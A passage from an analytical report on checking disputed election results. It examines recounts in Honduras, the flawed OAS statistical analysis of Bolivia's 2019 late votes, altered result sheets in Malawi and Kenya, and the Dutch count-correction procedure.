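Such a check would have flagged almost three quarters of all sheets, too many to be useful. As in Osun, the electronic record was incomplete. When a fingerprint or a device failed, staff could find the voter on the printed list, and the council had told them to take out the SIM cards if slow connections caused long delays. But device failures alone don't easily explain a difference of more than a quarter of the valid votes, because EU observers saw the devices in systematic use at nine out of ten polling units. Comparing the signatures in the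 voter lists with the sheets at a random sample of units would have shown which record was wrong.

A commission of the Honduran Congress raised a more technical objection. Citing the external auditor, it said that nobody had fully tested the seven validation rules or how they worked together. If so, the council did not know how many sound sheets the system would quarantine or how many bad ones it would let through. The commission was not neutral, since LIBRE and its allies led Congress at the time, but its complaint is specific enough that the auditor's test records could settle it.

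### The mayor of Tegucigalpa

The unfinished review mattered more in lower-level races. In the capital's mayoral race, Juan Diego Zelaya of the National Party beat the incumbent, Jorge Aldana of LIBRE, by fewer than 900 votes. Aldana said that at least 435 sheets, with about 100,000 votes, still awaited review. The result could have been reversed if the review had changed the gap between the candidates by an average of about two votes per sheet, compared with 78 per missing unit in the presidential contest.

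Ochoa, a partisan source, claimed that Aldana led on 241 of the 430 outstanding sheets and Zelaya on 183, with six tied. The number of sheets each candidate won does not give the number of votes, but it does make a different winner plausible.

According to Ochoa, the external auditor had identified 61 municipalities with margins below 5 per cent and a total of 879 inconsistent sheets, and recommended starting with the capital and the most populous of the 61. This was the right way to use scarce recounts. At the planned 45 minutes per sheet, 90 stations could have recounted all 879 sheets in less than eight hours. But when recounts resumed on 28 December, the boards began with Congress, and Hall ordered work on the municipalities only on 29 December. The next day, the council declared the remaining results based on 90.3 per cent of municipal sheets and 86.6 per cent of congressional ones,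 and left the rest to the Electoral Justice Tribunal.

### Courts, removals and reforms

On 31 December the EU Election Observation Mission (2025) urged the parties to take their disputes to the tribunal and supported timely recounts there. The tribunal, which also had one member from each large party, rejected Nasralla's three appeals on 5 January 2026, partly because he had filed too late. Four days later a majority of the tribunal rejected Aldana's request for a recount, citing his passivity and contradictions between his claims. The dissenting LIBRE magistrate called the decision "legally aberrant", according to Payes and Irías. The Supreme Court did not accept Aldana's appeal either, so no court examined whether the disputed sheets in the capital were correct.

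On 9 January, LIBRE legislators and three others in the outgoing Congress passed a decree ordering a complete recount, and President Xiomara Castro signed it. Opponents disputed the quorum and challenged the decree in the Supreme Court. Asfura took office on 27 January, before the court had ruled and without the recount.

In April the new Congress removed Ochoa and the LIBRE magistrate for allegedly obstructing the election. The two officials called their removal political retaliation. Whether or not it was justified, removing one party's officials did not change the arrangement that let a single councillor stop the corrections.

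In *Protecting Elections in Honduras*, published in August, Rodríguez Balmaceda (2026) still lists the main reforms as work to be done. She wants competitive examinations for key technical staff and, by the 2029 election, a results system run by the council itself. CEPR proposes a legal minimum for the accuracy of machine reading. If one had been in force, the rehearsal on 9 November could have disqualified the software three weeks before the election.

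## The statistical alarm over late votes in Bolivia, 2019

A statistical check is harder to verify than the sum that put a result sheet in quarantine in Honduras, which anyone could repeat. In Bolivia's presidential election of 20 October 2019, late result sheets put President Evo Morales just past the lead he needed to avoid a runoff. Observers from the Organization of American States (OAS) called the change hard to explain, and within three weeks Morales had resigned and left the country. Other researchers later explained most of the trend without fraud and found serious mistakes in the OAS's graphs, although some of its other findings still stand.

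### A quick count that stopped overnight

A Bolivian candidate with between 40 and 50 per cent of the vote avoids a runoff by leading the runner-up by ten points. Morales's candidacy was already in dispute, because in 2016 voters had refused to lift the limit on presidential terms, but a court had then let him stand. The European Union's *Bolivia 2019 Final Report*, by two election experts, cites a pre-election poll in which 68 per cent of Bolivians feared fraud.

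*Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2022) gives a broadly accurate description of the preliminary count. An operator photographed each result sheet and typed its figures into a phone app. Staff at a central office then typed the figures again from the photograph, and the sheet counted toward the running total only if the two entries matched. The official count was separate and slower, and relied on the paper sheets.

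At 7:40 p.m. the electoral authority had counted 83.8 per cent, and Morales led Carlos Mesa by 7.87 points. It published nothing more until about 6:30 the next evening, when the lead was 10.15 points. Central staff had verified about 91 per cent of all sheets by 8:07 p.m., when they stopped until morning, so the authority could have published another update that night. Polling units kept sending sheets after the staff stopped.

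Officials said at different times that they had wanted to avoid confusion with the official count, that they had always planned to stop at about 80 per cent, and that they had had technical problems. Bolivian prosecutors, helped by foreign experts, later blamed a series of technical errors, according to *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2024).

On 21 October, the OAS mission expressed concern at a "drastic and hard-to-explain change in the trend" (MercoPress, 2019). Its head, Manuel González, called the change "inexplicable" at a news conference (Reuters, *'Inexplicable'*). The official count ended with Morales 10.57 points ahead, about 35,000 votes more than he needed to avoid a runoff.

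### How a lead grows without fraud

A hypothetical district has ten polling units of 200 votes each. Seven are in towns and report first, each with 96 votes for X, 84 for Y and 20 for Z. The other three are in villages, each with 110 votes for X, 70 for Y and 20 for Z.

| Units counted | X | Y | Z | X's lead over Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven town units | 672 | 588 | 140 | 6.0 points |
| First village added | 782 | 658 | 160 | 7.8 points |
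| Second village added | 892 | 728 | 180 | 9.1 points |
| Third village added | 1,002 | 798 | 200 | 10.2 points |

With 70 per cent counted, X appears to be heading for a runoff. X then wins outright, although every sheet is correct.

Morales made this argument at 9:30 on election night, when he said that the remaining votes were rural and would go to him. For the final result to be right, he had to lead by about 24.5 points in the 16.2 per cent still uncounted at 7:40. This is high but plausible. When Idrobo and colleagues put all 34,555 sheets in order of transmission, Morales's average lead rose from near zero at first to about 40 points by the end of the evening.

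They think schooling explains much of this. Voters chosen by lot from a Bolivian polling unit's own register count its votes, so where voters have less schooling, the counters probably do too and take longer over the forms. Less educated voters also favoured Morales. Even a short delay could put a unit behind many others, because almost all units reported between 4:30 and 9 p.m. At the busiest time, ten extra minutes moved a unit from the 36th to the 46th percentile in the reporting order.

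To test the explanation, researchers measured how much Morales's lead grew with every 45 minutes of reporting time. The raw figure was 7.4 points. It fell to 4.3 after they allowed for the lowland region, where he was weaker, and to 3.7 after they added measures of education and rural population. Adding how each polling place had voted in the 2016 referendum, whose result nobody had contested, cut it to 1.9. Allowing for differences between departments reduced it to 0.8.

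The 2016 vote is the most persuasive evidence, because it shows that most of the places that reported late already supported Morales, whatever the reason for the delay. The role of schooling is less certain, because the researchers had education figures only for whole municipalities.

Reporting order can favour either side. In 2020 North Carolina had processed postal votes in advance, so Joe Biden led early there before losing the state. Pennsylvania began processing them only on election day, and Biden took 61 hours to overtake Donald Trump. A lawsuit put the odds of Pennsylvania's trend at one in a quadrillion, on the assumption that Biden should have won the same share of the last tenth of the count as of the rest.

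### What a jump would show

A sudden jump can be better evidence of fraud than a rising trend. If somebody with access to the server started adding votes at 8:07 p.m., sheets processed just before and just after should come from similar places but show different results. This argument works only if something really happened at the cut-off and the sheets on either side are otherwise alike.

The OAS looked for jumps in two reports, and the economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover did so again in 2024. But "late" could refer to when a polling unit sent its sheet, when central staff verified it, or when it entered the official count:

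| Claim | How the analysts ordered the sheets | What Idrobo and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| OAS preliminary report: Morales's share jumps after the overnight pause | Verification | A real jump, caused by the way verification restarted |
| OAS final report: his share jumps at 95 per cent | Verification | No sign of a jump with a suitable method |
| OAS final report: his share climbs steeply in the last 5 per cent | Official count | No steep climb once the times are in the right order |
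| Escobari and Hoover: his lead jumps at 95 per cent | Transmission | A real jump, but the 2016 vote jumps there too |

The overnight jump, which looked the most damning, could have resulted from how the system assigned sheets to central staff. It gave them a random sheet from those waiting rather than the earliest to arrive. This made little difference while staff kept up with arrivals, but by morning a large pool had built up, including the latest and most pro-Morales sheets. The first sheet verified after the pause was therefore likely to be much better for him than the last one before it.

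Idrobo and colleagues illustrate this with 100 sheets on which a candidate's share starts at 10 per cent and rises by half a point each time. If staff verify the first 50 in order, the 50th has 34.5 per cent. If they then draw from the rest at random, the next has an expected 47.25 per cent. (The researchers print 25 and 42.5 per cent, and repeat both in their 2024 paper. The slip doesn't affect the argument, but it is a reminder that careful people get this sort of thing wrong.)

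### The line that bent at the edge

The final OAS report, published on 4 December, moved the cut-off from 95.6 per cent of verified votes, when the pause occurred, to 95 per cent, which did not correspond to any particular event. Its graph still showed a jump, which Idrobo and colleagues traced to the choice of estimator, the method used to draw a smooth line through scattered points.

The OAS's statistician, Irfan Nooruddin, used local constant regression, which averages nearby data points. At a cut-off, all of those points lie on one side. Suppose a candidate's share rises by one percentage point per sheet, and the cut-off falls between a sheet with 50 per cent and one with 51. The last five sheets before the cut-off average 48 per cent, and the first five after it average 53, so the graph shows a five-point jump even though the share rose steadily. Local linear regression instead fits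 a sloping line to each side, and both lines reach the cut-off at 50.5 per cent.

With a linear method, the researchers estimated a jump of 2.7 points in Morales's vote share, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3. At 7:40 p.m., when publication stopped, the estimate was −1.8. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, so the OAS had no evidence of a surge. But the first interval is too wide to rule out a decisive jump. If Morales had gained 7.3 points in all the remaining verified sheets, entirely from Mesa, his national lead would have grown by about 0.7 points, slightly more than the 0.57 by which he exceeded the lead needed to avoid a runoff.

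The graph also left out about 1,500 sheets, 4.4 per cent of the total, which staff had never verified in the preliminary count because some polling units had no signal and some photographs were illegible. According to the report's text, the analysis included these sheets and treated them as late. If they were late, they made up 82 per cent of the last 5 per cent of votes, the group in question. The jump disappears when the missing sheets are added at the end.

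In *Comment on the 2019 Bolivia Presidential Election and OAS Statistical Analysis*, Nooruddin (2020) rejected both criticisms. He wrote that he had excluded nothing, since the sheets appeared in separate tables, and that his findings held with the linear method. But he also explained that sheets without a verification time could not go into the graph, which concedes that the graph omitted them. His new graphs with the linear method do not formally test whether a jump differs from chance, whereas the reanalysis did.

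### Evening sheets in the middle of the morning

Nooruddin released his data and code with his reply, eight months after the final report. According to CEPR's *OAS Persisted with “Election Fraud” Narrative Despite Lack of Evidence*, CEPR economist David Rosnick soon noticed that the official-count times had been sorted as text, so 7:01 p.m. came straight after 7:01 a.m. and well before 9:30 a.m. The sheets in the last 5 per cent of the graph were therefore not the last ones counted. When Idrobo and colleagues re-sorted the sheets by time, the steep climb disappeared.

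CEPR is a persistent critic of the OAS. It also commissioned an earlier study, by Jack Williams and Curiel (2020), which found no irregular trend. An earlier release of Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez's paper, *Do Shifts in Late-Counted Votes Signal Fraud?* (2020), lists CEPR among Rodríguez's affiliations. So the critics are not all independent of each other. But these ties don't affect whether the sorting error is real, and the journal that published the reanalysis had its own analyst replicate the results.

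Escobari and Hoover make a stronger argument than the OAS did. They compared polling units in the same building and found that later ones still favoured Morales slightly more. They estimate that the steeper trend in 2019 than in 2016 accounted for 2.88 points of his lead. If those points came from fraud, removing them would have forced a runoff. Idrobo and colleagues reply that a trend need not repeat three years later, especially if urban and rural voters have diverged politically. They also note that Bolivia assigns voters to units by surname, which is linked to ethnicity and schooling. Escobari and Hoover say that the pattern persists after they control for the first letter of surnames. Neither side has data on schooling in each unit, so this part of the dispute remains unresolved.

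The jump at 95 per cent of transmissions is much weaker evidence of fraud. The 2016 results for the same places show a jump at the same point, and fraud in 2019 could not have affected those results.

### The findings on servers and signatures

The OAS's *Electoral integrity analysis* (2019) covered the trend as only one of four subjects, along with the computer systems, the result sheets and the custody of election materials. Nooruddin stresses that his work accompanied 86 pages of other findings and that he never alleged fraud. The OAS's secretary general was less careful, and said after the preliminary report that fraud had been committed.

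The auditors found that the computer systems lacked adequate security and that somebody had modified data, so nobody could guarantee its integrity. DW's *'Overwhelming' evidence of Bolivia vote rigging* (2019) reports that the final audit also alleged the use of a hidden server. The reanalysis does not undermine these findings, because they did not depend on the trend. They show that officials or outsiders could have tampered, but not that they changed the result. Because the authority published every sheet online, anyone could compare the images with the official database. The European Union's experts did find some polling units where votes for Morales's party had been added during collation.

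The auditors also examined 333 doubtful sheets for forgery and found irregularities in 23 per cent of them, or about 77 sheets. These included forged signatures and a party delegate's handwriting on every sheet in a polling place. Each sheet covered at most 240 voters, so the 77 sheets could hold up to about 18,500 votes, roughly half of Morales's 35,000-vote cushion. The auditors had picked sheets that already looked wrong, so this figure cannot be used to estimate the national total.

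Two projections from sampled polling units, which put Morales only 4.5 and 5.3 points ahead, also deserve more attention than they got. Reporting order should not bias a random sample once every unit in it has reported. But if the organisers published before the slow units had reported, their samples were biased in the same direction as the early count. The list of units behind each projection would show whether this happened.

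CEPR's *Observing the Observers* acknowledges that the election had management problems but finds no evidence that they changed the outcome. This reading of the evidence seems right, though the margin was thin enough for modest fraud to change the outcome. A recount of the doubtful units could have settled more than any of the graphs, but Bolivian law did not allow one. Officials could only annul a unit's result and hold another vote there, and they annulled none.

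### Digits, turnout and fraud that leaves no trend

Other statistical tests look for signs of fraud in the numbers. Under Benford's law, the first digit d occurs with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30 per cent of figures should start with 1 and under 5 per cent with 9. The law holds for figures that range from very small to very large, which polling-unit results rarely do. In a unit with 180 votes, a candidate with 40 to 50 per cent gets between 72 and 90, so the first digit is always 7, 8 or 9. Under the law, those digits should come first only 15.5 per cent of the time. The test failed for the same reason after the 2020 US election, when people shared charts of Biden's precinct totals in Chicago as proof of fraud. The precincts were similar in size, so his totals bunched around a few first digits.

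Last digits are a better guide. In honest counts of reasonable size, all ten digits should be about equally common, and people who invent numbers tend to favour some of them. But a cheat who adds 50 votes to each honest total leaves every last digit unchanged.

Turnout tests look for units where nearly everybody voted, which can be a sign of stuffed ballot boxes. The European Union's experts found 45 Bolivian units with 100 per cent turnout. If people decided independently and voted at the national rate of 88.3 per cent, all 20 voters in a tiny unit would turn out about one time in 12, but the chance of all 240 voters in a larger unit doing so is almost zero. However, a recording error could also produce full turnout on paper, because the training materials had wrongly told staff to record unused ballots as invalid votes. If 200 of 240 registered voters came and staff followed that instruction,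 the sheet would show 240 ballots and full turnout, even though every candidate's votes were correct. A reviewer could spot the error from the 40 invalid votes, which a program that looked only at turnout would miss.

Mebane (2019) used a more elaborate model to look for votes that one party gained from abstainers or took from its rivals. The model estimated about 22,500 "fraudulent" votes for Morales, which Mebane concluded were not decisive. Removing them would leave Morales with a lead of about 10.2 points. If they all belonged to Mesa, though, the lead would be 9.8 points and there would have been a runoff. Mebane's conclusion therefore depends on how accurately the model separates invented votes from stolen ones.

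These methods can also miss fraud entirely. CEPR simulated fraud by adding false votes evenly to all the units of polling places that had missed the first announcement. Models that compared early and late units in the same building detected nothing, because every unit there had shifted by the same amount.

### What a reviewer would have caught

Counting the rows behind the graph would have shown that the graph included about 33,000 sheets instead of 34,555. Anyone who scrolled through the time column would have seen the sorting error, and a specialist in this kind of test would have questioned the estimator. These checks would have taken perhaps a day. Idrobo and colleagues suggest publishing the data and code with the report when there is no time for a full review, and Rosnick's quick discovery supports this suggestion.

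Only somebody who knew how the count worked could give the innocent explanation for the overnight jump. The software company NEOTEC had described the random order in a report dated 28 October, 13 days before the OAS published its preliminary findings. Before its first statement, on 21 October, the mission could have tested Morales's claim about rural votes by looking up how the places with missing results had voted in 2016. It could also have condemned the electoral authority's indefensible silence without commenting on the trend.

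The OAS had made a similar mistake before. Nooruddin also wrote its analysis of the 2017 election in Honduras. He reported that the opposition's lead had collapsed in the same way in every department, which raised suspicion. Idrobo and colleagues found that the departmental graphs were identical in shape and scale, apparently because each one repeated the national trend.

The statistical analysis of Bolivia's late votes influenced events before anyone could check it. The government had agreed in advance that the audit would be binding, and Morales promised a new election on the day the preliminary report appeared, 10 November. The head of the armed forces then suggested that Morales resign, and he did so that afternoon. The trend in late votes was not the only cause of these events, since protests had begun when the count stopped and the audit had other grounds. By 20 November the Inter-American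 Commission on Human Rights had reported 25 deaths in the unrest.

The OAS later reaffirmed its findings and criticised a review that Bolivian prosecutors had commissioned from the University of Salamanca, as The Rio Times' *Bolivia says OAS audit on the 2019 elections is "unilateral" and "biased"* reports. That review is not a neutral source either, because Morales's party had returned to power in 2020. CEPR's *OAS Continues to Dodge Accountability for Actions in the 2019 Bolivian Election* argues that the organisation has never answered for the errors. By contrast, the authorities had detained 37 of Bolivia's election officials by the day after the preliminary report.

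## What irregular forms in Malawi and Kenya turned out to mean

Officials in Malawi altered most of the result sheets from the presidential election of 21 May 2019, many of them with correction fluid. Anyone could see these changes on the sheets, whereas the suspicious pattern in Bolivia showed up only on a graph. The High Court annulled Malawi's election in February 2020. Researchers who later examined the sheets found no sign that the alterations had favoured any candidate, and a study of Kenya's 2013 election came to a similar conclusion. Neither study estimates the share of alterations that were fraudulent, but the Kenyan data allow a rough upper limit.

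### The Tipp-Ex election

The incumbent, Peter Mutharika, won 1,940,709 votes to Lazarus Chakwera's 1,781,740, according to the Malawi Supreme Court of Appeal's *MSCA Constitutional Appeal No. 1 of 2020* (2020). Saulos Chilima came third.

Malawi's result sheet, Form 66C, has 13 rows. Seven are for the candidates' votes, and the other six account for the ballot papers (received, unused, spoilt, null and void, valid, and cast). A polling unit with more than 800 registered voters had two or more "streams", which were separate voting lines with separate counts. Its presiding officer had to fill in a column for each stream and add the columns together.

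Officers took the sheets to a collation centre in the constituency, where staff told many of them that the ballot-paper rows did not balance. These officers were instructed to change those rows but not the candidates' votes. Some painted over the old figures with Tipp-Ex. Others spoiled the original sheet and copied everything onto a duplicate.

For *How to Distinguish Human Error From Election Fraud*, Ahlbäck and Jablonski (2025) collected the scanned sheets for the country's 5,002 polling units and recorded by hand which rows had edits and whether the officer had used the right form. They found edits on 3,513 presidential sheets, or 71.8 per cent of those they analysed. The average sheet had edits in 2.8 rows. The rows for valid votes and ballots cast had edits on 40 to 45 per cent of sheets, and the candidates' rows had edits on 10 per cent or fewer. The last figure seems to apply to each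 row separately, so the share of sheets with an edit in at least one candidate's row may be higher. On 34.4 per cent of the sheets, the officer had used a duplicate or a form meant for another polling unit.

These rates depend on what counts as an edit. The 2019 election's outside auditors, BDO, reported correction fluid or other amendments on about 30 per cent of the roughly 1,100 sheets they received at the national centre. Edits were also common in the 2014 election, before Malawi introduced the new electronic collation system, when 66 per cent of sheets had them. The new software rejected sheets with arithmetic errors, which probably made the problem worse, but most of the problem predated the software.

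### Did the alterations move votes?

Chakwera and Chilima said that officials had altered the sheets to help Mutharika. If so, the altered sheets should differ from the others in ways that researchers can test:

| Comparison | What fraud for Mutharika should produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edited and unedited sheets in the same constituency | More votes for him on edited sheets | No clear difference |
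| Official figures and those that observers recorded at about 4,700 polling units | Official figures above the observers', mainly on edited sheets | No clear difference |
| The 2019 election and the 2020 rerun | A larger fall in his vote where sheets had edits | No clear difference |
| Streams in the same polling unit, which voters joined by surname | Unusual gaps between streams where sheets had edits | No clear difference |

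The comparison with the observers' figures is the most persuasive. Observers from a civic group, the National Initiative for Civic Education, wrote down the results before the sheets went to the collation centres, where much of the editing took place. To produce Mutharika's whole lead of 158,969 votes, the edits would have needed to shift the gap between him and Chakwera by an average of 45 votes per edited sheet. A shift that large should have shown up, but the average difference between the two sets of figures was small.

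The same method has exposed fraud elsewhere. Ahlbäck and Jablonski cite a study of Afghanistan's 2010 election that found that figures changed between the polling unit and the final result in 78 per cent of cases. The study also found that the changes favoured candidates with close links to staff at the collation centres.

The observers' figures also contain errors. The researchers dropped 180 of the figures because they showed more votes for the candidates than the polling unit had registered voters. The figures also can't reveal cheating that happened before or during the count. The 2020 comparison is even weaker because Chakwera and Chilima ran on a joint ticket and voters knew about the scandal.

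### Using the 800-voter limit to isolate error

Larger polling units had more edits, but that alone does not show that paperwork caused them. Large units may also be busier, more urban or more tempting to people who want to cheat.

The rule on streams allows a fairer comparison through a regression discontinuity design, the same kind of test used to look for jumps in Bolivia's late votes. A polling unit with 790 registered voters is much like one with 810, but the larger one had two streams, so its officer had to write twice as many figures and work out a column of totals. A jump in edits at exactly 800 voters would therefore point to the extra paperwork. Voters could not easily have caused such a jump by choosing their polling unit, since they had to register where they lived.

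Ahlbäck and Jablonski estimate that a second stream raised the share of presidential sheets with edits by 24.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 13 to 36. The increase was 20.3 points in the parliamentary election and 12.6 in the local one, although the local result was not significant under a stricter method. The researchers found no similar jump at false cut-offs between 400 and 1,200 voters.

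Their second test used the supply of ballot papers, which came in booklets of 100. Each polling unit received enough for its registered voters plus 3 per cent, rounded up to the next hundred. A unit in Kasungu with 1,130 voters received 1,200 papers, or six booklets for each of its two streams. A two-stream unit in Mchinji received 1,300, so its officer had to split a booklet or give one stream more than the other. That officer's sheet shows 650 for each stream, written over correction fluid.

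Where the booklets did not divide evenly, 19 per cent of sheets had an edit in the row for papers received. An even division cut this share by about six percentage points, or a third, but reduced the total number of edited rows by only about a tenth.

Both results are good evidence that harder paperwork leads to more alterations. They do not explain every alteration, since sheets from single-stream units also had plenty, and a complicated sheet might also make cheating easier to hide. The researchers say that these two tests are not evidence for or against fraud. The results do suggest that no longer asking tired officers to account for every stream separately would be an easy improvement. Zambia has already made that change.

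### The 180 extra votes

The High Court of Malawi's judgment in *Constitutional Reference No. 1 of 2019* reproduces the figures from one sheet in enough detail to check them. Peter Lackson, a witness for Chakwera, read them out from a party agent's copy. In the second stream, the candidates' votes add up to 581, but the presiding officer had written 401 valid votes and 403 ballots cast. Lackson said somebody had added 180 votes. The judges checked a sample of his figures and agreed that votes were missing or in excess.

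| | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot papers received | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Unused | 400 | 16 | 416 |
| Spoilt | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Papers that should be in the box** | **594** | **584** | **1,178** |
| Candidates' votes, added up | 592 | 581 | 1,173 |
| Null and void | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Papers counted** | **595** | **583** | **1,178** |
| Ballots cast, as the officer wrote it | 595 | 403 | 998 |

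Judging by the ballot papers, the officer most likely just added up the second stream wrongly and wrote 401 instead of 581. Across the two streams, the number of papers counted exactly matches the number that should have been in the boxes. Each stream is out by one, in opposite directions, as would happen if one voter used the wrong box. The Commission's version, on a duplicate form, gave 584 ballots cast, which is within one of the papers counted.

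This does not prove that the officer was honest. If somebody had marked 180 unused papers and put them in the box, the accounts would also balance, and 403 could be the real number of voters. Counting the names marked off on the voter register would have shown which explanation was right.

### Why the annulment could still stand

The case against the Malawi Electoral Commission did not depend on that sheet. The five judges found that officers had made the ballot-paper rows agree without recounting any papers, sometimes while the logbooks with the original figures were locked inside the ballot boxes. Most of the party agents who had signed the sheets at the polling units were absent by then. The Commission used about 1,408 duplicate sheets, which carried more than 1.6 million votes, and could not say where the originals were. It told its auditors to approve handwritten amendments and announced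 the result before investigating them. The judges calculated from the percentages in BDO's report that 3,864 sheets had never reached the auditors at the national centre.

The Commission's manual had told officers to leave such discrepancies alone and flag them for the national centre. Officers who changed the figures instead removed the discrepancy that the centre was meant to see. In the invented unit 014, suppose a dishonest officer writes 137 votes for X instead of 187. The candidates' votes now add up to 342, so the officer also changes valid votes from 392 to 342 and ballots cast from 407 to 357. The only visible edits are in the totals. An honest officer who first miscopied the totals and then corrected them would leave edits in the same two rows. Reviewers could tell the two sheets apart only by comparing X's votes with the logbook or an agent's copy.

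The researchers asked whether the alterations favoured a candidate, while the judges had to decide whether the Commission had followed the law and whether anyone could trust its result. Thousands of honest corrections can still leave a record that nobody can verify. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the annulment in May 2020, defining fairness in its judgment as "conducting elections by the rules of engagement". It agreed that the use of Tipp-Ex was a gross irregularity and said officials should have reported errors to the district or national centre, according to Nyasa Times' *DPP's Ben Phiri acknowledged 'confusion' in electoral process*.

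This approach was far easier on petitioners than the one in Osun. The Attorney General, who represented the Commission, cited Nigerian rulings that require eyewitnesses as well as documents. The High Court replied that Malawian law did not require both, and that an altered official record could be sufficient evidence. It also accepted samples of the paperwork, because going through all of it would be too much for a losing candidate. In any case, more than 600 presiding officers had admitted in sworn statements to making alterations.

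The judges found no proof of bribery or intimidation, and rejected a claim that an officer at a school in Blantyre had altered figures for Mutharika. But at three polling units, logbooks and result sheets suggested that officers had reduced Chakwera's vote and altered the ballot-paper rows to hide it. From this and Lackson's evidence, the judges concluded that officers had used the alterations to conceal votes they had added or taken away. That conclusion went too far, since three units picked out by a party's witness are weak evidence about 3,500 altered sheets. The number of units was small partly because the Commission had failed to disclose many of the logbooks.

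The judges held that the petitioners had proved their case "both qualitatively and quantitatively", so Ahlbäck and Jablonski understate the ruling when they write that the court did not try to settle the quantitative dispute.

AfricanLII's *Inescapable conclusion Malawi polls fatally flawed say ConCourt judges* (2020) reports that the judges also would not accept exhaustion as an excuse again, because it had been a problem at the previous election and the Commission had appointed extra staff in response. The 2020 rerun partly supports the judges. Its sheets had almost no edits, so the Commission could have avoided most of the problem, although officers in the rerun had only one contest to count instead of three. A judge had already recommended a simpler remedy in a 2014 case. Whoever altered a sheet would sign the change along with all the party agents, and the Commission would keep a record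 of the old and new figures in words.

### Teaching software to spot irregular forms in Kenya

Kenya's 2013 presidential election produced about 30,000 result sheets, called Forms 34A. Warner and colleagues had research assistants code a random sample of 3,000 by hand for nine kinds of irregularity. Two people coded each form and a third settled disagreements, which affected only 3 per cent of the coded values. The researchers then trained neural networks, programs that learn which shapes in an image go with a given label, on 2,000 of these forms. They used another 500 to choose the best versions and the last 500 for a final test.

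| Irregularity | Share of test forms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Edited figures | 31.6% | 0.928 |
| No official stamp | 25.7% | 0.988 |
| At least one party agent did not sign | 7.7% | 0.989 |
| Agents' signatures look identical | 5.0% | 0.998 |
| No agent signed | 4.9% | 1.000 |
| No agents listed | 4.0% | 0.997 |
| Missing QR code | 0.9% | 0.998 |
| Presiding officer did not sign | 0.7% | 0.997 |
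| Poor scan | 0.2% | 1.000 |

The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of flags that are right, with recall (R), the share of irregular forms that the program flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The researchers put the error rate for edited figures at about 4.8 forms in every 100. At that rate, there would be about 1,300 mistakes among the 27,000 forms that nobody had coded. That is accurate enough for studying averages but not for accusing a particular officer.

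The scores for the rarest problems are less impressive than they look. Only three or four of the 500 test forms would have lacked the presiding officer's signature, so a single mistake in finding them would have lowered the score below 0.9. The score of 0.997 is possible only if the researchers measured how well the program recognised signed forms. By that measure, a program that labelled every form as signed would score about 0.996.

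Even a perfect score would show only that the program can detect edited forms. To find out why forms were edited, the researchers checked whether edits were linked to the results. Turnout was 0.4 percentage points lower where forms had been edited. Uhuru Kenyatta's vote share and the winning margin did not differ, to two decimal places, between edited and unedited forms.

Next, they treated the placement of election observers as an experiment. A civic coalition had sent observers to every 32nd polling unit on a list, plus extra ones in three urban counties, for a total of 1,727. Observers should discourage cheating but do little to prevent arithmetic mistakes. Edits were only about one percentage point less common where an observer was present, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

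This result gives a rough limit on how much of the editing could have been fraudulent. With 1,727 observed units, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, so the true reduction could have been as large as 3.2 points. About 32 per cent of forms had edits, so if observers prevented all fraudulent edits, at most about a tenth of the edits elsewhere were fraudulent. If they prevented only half, the limit would be a fifth.

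The researchers also examined 500 edited forms and compared the original entries with the new ones wherever the originals were still legible. The median change to totals such as valid votes and ballots cast was zero. Only 26 forms had a change of more than ten, and in almost every case the officer had written a figure on the wrong line. This is the most direct evidence of honest mistakes in either country, although the changes listed exclude the candidates' own votes.

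Workload seems to have mattered in Kenya too. Forms had significantly fewer edits where officials had divided a polling place into units of about 400 voters than where a single unit had just under 800.

The study's finding that missing stamps and signatures were much more common in opposition strongholds than in government ones looks doubtful. The raw rates were 24 per cent in opposition strongholds and 34 per cent in government ones. The order reverses only in a model that adjusts for each constituency, but the researchers defined strongholds by county. Since each constituency lies within one county, the adjustment leaves almost nothing from which to estimate the effect of a stronghold, so the raw rates seem more reliable.

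### What an average can hide

Kenyatta avoided a runoff by fewer than 10,000 votes out of more than 12 million. An effect on vote share that rounds to 0.00 could be as large as half a percentage point. Across the 32 per cent of forms with edits, half a point would be about 19,000 votes, enough to decide whether there was a runoff. The Kenyan study is therefore good evidence against large-scale rigging on the forms, but it cannot show that Kenyatta really passed 50 per cent. Malawi's margin was much wider, so finding no effect there is stronger evidence about who won.

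Both studies also start from visible faults. A competent cheat would write false figures neatly on an official form and get it stamped, leaving nothing for a coder or a neural network to find. Ballot stuffing would not produce edits either. Software that flags messy forms may therefore send reviewers mainly to forms filled in by overworked officers. Voters also misread messy forms. Ahlbäck and Jablonski cite experiments from 2025 in which Malawians often took edits or missing signatures as signs of an unreliable or fraudulent count.

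Even if irregular sheets are innocent on average, a particular sheet may not be. In Malawi, the same officer had signed the collation sheets for two constituencies, Rumphi West and Mzuzu City, and the figures on them were identical. The Commission collected sworn statements from hundreds of presiding officers, but the judges found no explanation from this officer.

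## Count checks and corrections in the Netherlands, 2023 to 2026

Dutch municipalities had a milder version of the problem in Malawi, where officers changed figures that did not balance and often left no record of the originals. Dutch officials who found a mistake while adding up the results sometimes corrected it, but no law allowed them to, and they had nowhere to record the change. Since 1 January 2023, the law has specified who investigates a discrepancy, when they must recount and how they publish a correction. In *Nieuwe procedure vaststelling verkiezingsuitslag*, an evaluation for the interior ministry, Blom, van der Tuin and Maat (2025) concluded that the new procedure helps reduce errors but creates far more work than the government had expected.

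### From the polling unit to the final result

The Dutch vote on paper and count by hand. The main check compares the number of accredited voters with the number of ballots. A gap is called a count difference, and it can occur without a miscount, for example when a voter leaves with the ballot paper. A count error is a vote that officials missed or gave to the wrong party or candidate. Swapping two candidates' results creates many count errors but no count difference.

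Both numbers in this test come from counting paper documents. Staff count the voting passes and proxy forms that voters hand in to get the number of accredited voters. Officials can therefore recount either number days later, whereas the dispute in Osun was about what a device had sent to a server.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. On election night, staff at the polling unit count the ballots. Under local counting they count the votes for every party and candidate. Under central counting they count only by party, and a fresh team counts the candidates' votes in one hall the next day. In June 2024, 189 municipalities chose central counting and 156 local.
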